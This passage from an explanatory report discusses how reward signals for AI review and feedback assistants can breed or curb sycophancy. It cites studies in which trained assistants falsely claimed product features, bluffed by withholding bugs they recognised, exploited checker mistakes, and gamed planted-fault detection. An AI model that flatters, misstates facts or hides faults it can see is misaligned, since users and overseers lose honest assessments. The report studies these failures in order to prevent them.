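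Approval can even reduce flattery if people greatly value the best honest reviews. Suppose, as before, that reviews with undeserved praise earn 1.4 more than ordinary honest ones. But now one honest review in twenty catches a serious error, and authors are so grateful that it earns 4 more than an ordinary honest review. The share of undeserved praise becomes:

| β | All honest reviews earn the same | One honest review in twenty earns 4 more |
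|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 40% |
| 1 | 63% | 32% |
| 2 | 88% | 4% |

Flattery still gets a higher average reward in the last column, so weak training makes it more common. Stronger training makes it less common because the exponential gives enormous weight to the few reviews with very high rewards. For the same reason, a few flattering reviews with extremely high rewards could make flattery more common even if most flattering reviews got low rewards.

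For the hopeful case to hold, authors would have to choose the review that caught the error over the flattering one 93% of the time, according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Some probably would if they saw that critical review a week before submission, but the evidence on outcome bias makes this hard to believe of authors who have just learned that the same review recommends rejection.

A developer can check which case applies before training the assistant. The developer would have the assistant write two kinds of reviews for papers with confirmed faults: some that praise the paper and others, of similar length and tone, that point out the fault. The developer would then score the reviews with the reward model and compare the average exp(β × reward) of the two kinds, weighting each review by how often the original model would produce it. If the average is higher for praise, the developer should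 change the reward, for instance by subtracting a penalty for unearned agreement.

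## Building a reward from evidence other than approval

Shapira and colleagues calculated how large a penalty for unearned agreement has to be. They wanted to stop training from making sycophancy more common while changing the assistant as little as possible in other ways. Their corrected reward is:

corrected reward = reward − λ × A

For feedback, we can set A to 1 when a review contains undeserved praise and to 0 otherwise. The smallest sufficient penalty is:

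λ = (1 ÷ β) × ln(m₁ ÷ m₀), or zero if that is negative

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over the original model's reviews that contain undeserved praise, and m₀ is the same average over its other reviews. Shapira and colleagues prove that this method stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced, of all the ways to keep the behaviour from growing.

If undeserved praise always earns 1.4 more than an honest review, λ is 1.4 at every strength of training. The penalty is smaller in the hopeful case, where the one honest review in twenty that catches a serious error earns 4 more:

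| β | Undeserved praise without a penalty | Penalty needed to keep it at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 32% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 4% | 0 |

The penalty only stops flattery from growing, so an assistant that began with undeserved praise in 30% of its reviews can still end with 30%. A developer who wants less flattery can raise the penalty. In the simpler case, doubling it to 2.8 would cut the share to about 10% at β = 1.

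Knowing when A should be 1 is harder. The developer needs to detect praise and to know whether the work deserved it, because penalising all praise would make the assistant too harsh on good papers. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a language model judge or a small trained classifier to detect agreement, but warn that an assistant may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. An assistant could also avoid detection by not mentioning the statistical test in the reading-programme paper instead of praising it, which would leave the author no better off.

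Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a score for agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. That result supports the general approach, but developers of feedback assistants still need evidence about the work being judged.

### Rating advice after seeing the consequences

People who rate advice as soon as they get it have to guess how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence the guess by sounding optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore had raters judge advice after seeing its consequences, which a language model simulated because real ones are slow to arrive and can hurt people.

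In Liang and colleagues' main task, a shopping chatbot has access to the features and prices of three products, and the customer has to ask it about them. The customer needs one feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and prefers to pay less. Liang and colleagues define the customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For a product with the feature, utility is the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid.

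A large model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and chose between pairs of conversations. The researchers used 10,000 such choices to train much smaller assistants. With Llama 2 7B as the assistant, the results were:

| When the simulated customers judged | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After learning whether the purchase met their need | 0.41 | 0.18 |

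During ordinary training, satisfaction rose while utility fell so far that customers would have been better off buying nothing. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Simulated hindsight reversed the fall in utility. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses.

They then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B:

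| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from decisions to return the item | 64% | 23% |

An ordinary satisfaction survey would have found almost no difference between these assistants.

The models are small and old, and the raters in training were simulated. In a separate check, the simulated customer's preference matched that of most human participants in all ten scenarios. This is encouraging, but the test was very small.

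None of the tasks involved feedback on work, which is a bigger limitation for our purposes. The shopping simulator could look up whether a television had 8K resolution, but to show the reading-programme paper's author a failed replication, a simulator would first have to detect that the statistical test was wrong. A developer with a model that can find such faults might as well use it as the reviewer. The developer could get around this by planting the fault, because the simulation would then only have to show somebody discovering a fault the developer already knows about.

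Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can make mistakes as long as they don't depend on what the assistant says, because the assistant then gains nothing by misleading the customer. When the small assistant's own model simulated the outcomes, true utility was still positive, at 0.12. But simulation doesn't help with a fault it never reveals. In one of their examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with hindsight said that a $950 model was the only suitable one, although it had information about another at $770. The dishwasher the customer bought worked, so they had no reason to complain.

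An assistant could also escape blame by discouraging people from acting. In the human study, customers who bought nothing received no further information. If training worked the same way for papers, an assistant could avoid bad ratings by telling authors not to submit.

### Learning from authors' replies

Authors' replies to reviewers arrive within weeks and show what authors did about real criticisms. For *RBTACT*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 75,542 criticisms and the replies to them from 4,825 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. GPT-5 sorted the replies into five groups, and its labels matched human labels 89% of the time.

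| What the author's reply does | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Reports a specific change already made | 44.3% |
| Promises a specific change | 10.0% |
| Promises vaguely to revise | 2.7% |
| Defends the paper and changes nothing | 41.1% |
| Deflects or reframes the criticism | 1.8% |

The researchers treated this order as a ranking. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate human criticisms. They then used 21,822 pairs of criticisms of the same aspect of the same paper, such as its theory or its experiments, to train it to favour the criticism whose reply ranked higher. They used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains the assistant on such pairs without a separate reward model.

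Three people with reviewing experience then rated the resulting comments on 50 papers. Training on replies raised the small model's actionability score from 3.28 to 3.46 out of 5. GPT-5-chat, a general model with no such training, scored 3.38, which was not significantly different. The raters also found GPT-5-chat's comments more helpful overall (4.47 against 4.26).

A change doesn't prove that the criticism was right. Authors reported a specific change for 60.6% of criticisms about presentation, but for only 33.2% of those about theory and 32.9% of those about novelty. Comparing criticisms of the same aspect keeps the assistant from learning to favour presentation, but some requests within each aspect are much easier to satisfy than others. One reviewer of the reading-programme paper might ask for a confidence interval, and another might say that the test must compare schools. If the author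 adds the interval and defends the test, this pair trains the assistant to prefer the request for an interval, even though the interval will also be wrong if it treats the pupils as independent. In about 78% of the training pairs, the preferred criticism led to a change or a promise and the other led to neither.

Authors also want a better score from the reviewer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some promises are strategic, and their labels depend on what authors wrote, not on a comparison of the two versions of the paper. A change that takes a lot of work is somewhat better evidence, although an author may run a pointless experiment to satisfy a reviewer who could help get the paper rejected. An admission that the main result disappears after a correction would be much stronger evidence, because the author has strong reasons not to make it. A developer could label such admissions separately.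 Refusals to make a change are ambiguous too, since the author may be correcting a misreading or defending a mistake.

*ACTREVIEW* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses authors' replies to find remedies rather than to produce a ranking. GPT-5.4 read each criticism with the author's reply, then rewrote the criticism to state the problem and suggest what to change, where and how. For example, if a reviewer had only called the statistics unconvincing and the author had responded by comparing schools, the rewritten comment would ask for that comparison. The rewritten comment never mentions the reply, so it looks like part of a first review. People who audited 500 rewritten examples found 84.8% acceptable.

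The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on examples from three conferences and then used reinforcement learning with a separate scoring guide for each case. GPT-5.4 wrote each guide after seeing two good answers and several of the assistant's attempts, so the guide could target the assistant's mistakes. An AI judge scored the assistant's suggestions 62.8 before reinforcement learning and 73.4 after. Using an AI judge's direct scores as the reward, without any guide, helped less, raising the score to 68.7. A single guide shared by all cases was the only reward that brought no gain, with a score of 61.0.

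Human raters preferred ActReview's suggestions to GPT-5.1's 56.8% of the time, counting ties as half, but only 51.3% of the time on technical accuracy. ActReview's advantage was mostly in how useful its suggestions were for revision. In a separate test of 175 cases, 28.0% of ActReview's outputs contained a technical error, and 6.3% contained a severe one.

Ma and colleagues leave irreparable flaws out of their benchmark, and their training method depends on authors having offered a remedy. An assistant trained this way may therefore be less likely to say that a study can't be saved. If the reading-programme team had used only two schools, one with the programme and one without, no reanalysis could separate the programme's effect from other differences between the schools. The training data also contained no cases where the paper lacked the weakness in question. When the researchers asked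 about 360 absent weaknesses, the assistant wrongly said the weakness was present 21.7% of the time. GPT-5.4 rewrote the data, wrote the guides and did much of the scoring, so the assistant could have learned GPT-5.4's preferences as well as good reviewing.

### Rewarding correct and important criticisms

In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) reward the quality of each criticism because they consider authors' replies too noisy. A criticism counts as good if its premises are correct and it raises at least a moderate doubt about a main claim or its central evidence. They collected 23,215 criticisms of 989 ICLR papers, 62% from human reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 labelled 27.1% as good, 27.9% as correct but not important enough, and 45.0% as incorrect or uncertain.

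GPT-5.4 produced these labels, but the researchers checked a sample by having three experts judge 226 of the criticisms. GPT-5.4's labels correlated with the experts' labels (0.62) about as well as the experts' labels did with one another (0.60). The experts' agreement is not a very high standard, but having experts label everything would be expensive. Kim and colleagues' scientists spent about nine and a half minutes per criticism. At that rate, labelling this collection would take about 3,700 hours, or two years of full-time work, and reinforcement learning keeps producing new criticisms that need labels.

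The reward combines precision, counting only good criticisms, with recall of the known good ones:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either part is low. To see what each part of the reward contributed, Ryu and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 47.4% | 51.4% | 45.1 |
| No credit for covering known faults | 65.0% | 10.3% | 13.2 |
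| No check on correctness | 13.1% | 53.0% | 17.6 |
| No check on importance | 52.8% | 35.2% | 36.1 |

When the reward gave no credit for coverage, most of the assistant's criticisms were good, but it missed nine-tenths of the known faults. When the reward didn't include a check on correctness, the assistant made many criticisms that looked relevant, but most were false or trivial. Rewarding only precision would risk the first failure, and rewarding only the number of planted errors found would risk the second.

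The complete reward worked well for a small model. PaperCritic's average F1 of 45.1 beat Claude Opus 5's 39.1, although Claude had much higher recall (73.8%, with 29.3% precision). When Gemini 3.8 Flash did the grading instead of GPT-5.4, PaperCritic still led, but Claude's recall fell to 54.2%, so these figures depend heavily on the grader. Seven experts each compared PaperCritic's review of a paper with one by DeepSeek V4 Flash, and five preferred PaperCritic's, but seven experts are too few to settle anything.

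Training on papers also improved results on code and stories. The average F1 on a code-review test rose from 7.2 to 10.5, and the share of errors found in stories rose from 78% to 90%. Imitating good criticisms had lowered both scores, but reinforcement learning then raised them above their starting levels.

An assistant trained this way can still exploit mistakes in the model that checks correctness. Precision fell by 27 points when a weaker checker was used during training. The list of known faults is also incomplete, so finding a serious fault that nobody had noticed doesn't raise the assistant's recall.

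### Planted bugs and the price of a false alarm

Software can be checked without people labeling the work, because a computer can run the code. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes an AI judge of coding agents' work whose training reward comes mostly from unit-test results. The judge learns only whether code passes the tests, which may miss bugs and don't show whether the code is easy to maintain. *CIVER* (2026) checks individual review comments by making targeted interventions. It distinguished defective code from its repaired version 77% of the time, so using its verdicts as rewards would still teach an assistant quite a few mistakes.

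The rewards for finding a fault and for finding nothing also need to be set carefully. In Bottman and Oblomkov's (2026) *Honesty Is a Race*, small models judged short Python functions, half of them with a planted bug. Answering "correct" earned a fixed reward, because no test can prove a program correct. Answering "buggy" earned a reward only if the model gave an input that made the function fail and a program confirmed the failure.

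Before training, one model's inputs exposed the bug 73.5% of the time. If answering "correct" earns a reward of 1, the reward for a confirmed bug must exceed 1.36 (1 ÷ 0.735) for reporting to earn more on average when the function is buggy. When the reward was slightly below this threshold, the model almost stopped reporting bugs. When reporting earned twice as much as "correct" on average, the model kept reporting most bugs and still recognised 79% of the correct functions, about as many as before training. When reporting earned three times as much, the model reported 93% of the bugs but recognised only 45% of the correct functions.

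In a related logic task, the internal activity of models that had stopped reporting still differed between the two kinds of problem. Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that these models were bluffing. A feedback assistant could likewise learn not to mention faults it can recognise.

Training only on faulty work caused the opposite problem. In a single run with only buggy functions, the model went from recognising 80% of correct functions to recognising none within 30 training steps. Because "buggy" was always the right answer, training never penalised the model for calling a correct function buggy. A developer who plants a serious error in every training paper could easily produce an assistant that reports one in every paper it reviews. The training set should therefore include papers that experts consider sound, and the reward should fall when the assistant invents a serious fault in them.

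The assistant might also learn to recognise edited passages instead of the faults planted in them. If a language model writes the edits, their style may differ from the surrounding text. The developer can test for this by having the same model reword other passages without changing their meaning. If the assistant criticises the reworded passages more often than the originals, it is partly detecting edits.

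Planted errors also tend to be the kinds that are easy to plant. Litvak's hardest errors were deletions, so a reward based only on false statements would do little to train an assistant to notice what is missing from a paper. Planted errors of the kinds used in training are no longer an independent check on quality, so the developer should keep some types of fault out of training and test the assistant on them afterwards, along with real faults that experts have confirmed.

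### What recipients' ratings can still teach

Each signal corrects some biases and leaves others:

| Signal | Who supplies it | When it arrives | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement penalty | A detector of undeserved praise | At once | Growth of flattery during training | Flattery in the original model, and silence about faults |
| Simulated consequences | A simulator and a rater | At once | Approval based on false hopes | Faults the simulation doesn't reveal |
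| Real consequences | Recipients and affected third parties | Months or years later | Approval based on false hopes | Faults nobody discovers |
| Authors' replies | Recipients | Weeks later | Vague comments | A preference for easy requests |
| Planted faults and software tests | The developer | At once | Approval of feedback that misses a known fault | Faults unlike the planted ones, and false alarms if sound work is missing |
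| Labels for each criticism | Outside experts, or a model checked against them | About ten minutes per criticism for experts, seconds for a model | Credit for false or trivial criticisms | The labellers' shared mistakes, and faults nobody listed |
| Satisfaction ratings | Recipients | Within minutes | Confusing or disrespectful comments | Outcome bias, length bias and missed faults |

Recipients' ratings are still useful for teaching an assistant how to express a criticism. The assistant can write two versions of a review with the same criticisms and verdict and about the same length, and the author can choose the clearer one. Because both versions mention the faulty statistical test, training on that choice can't reward the assistant for leaving it out. It could still reward wording that makes the fault sound minor, so the developer should ask another reader how serious the fault seems in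 each version and discard pairs where the answers differ.

Recipients can also report misreadings. The developer should have someone check each report and lower the reward only for confirmed mistakes. Otherwise, authors could train the assistant to drop criticisms they dislike.

Ratings may become more informative once other evidence has made the assistant more accurate. In Liang and colleagues' human study, customers' immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the assistant trained with hindsight, but showed no significant correlation for the assistant trained on immediate judgments. A developer who saw the first result and went back to training on immediate ratings alone could easily lose that correlation.
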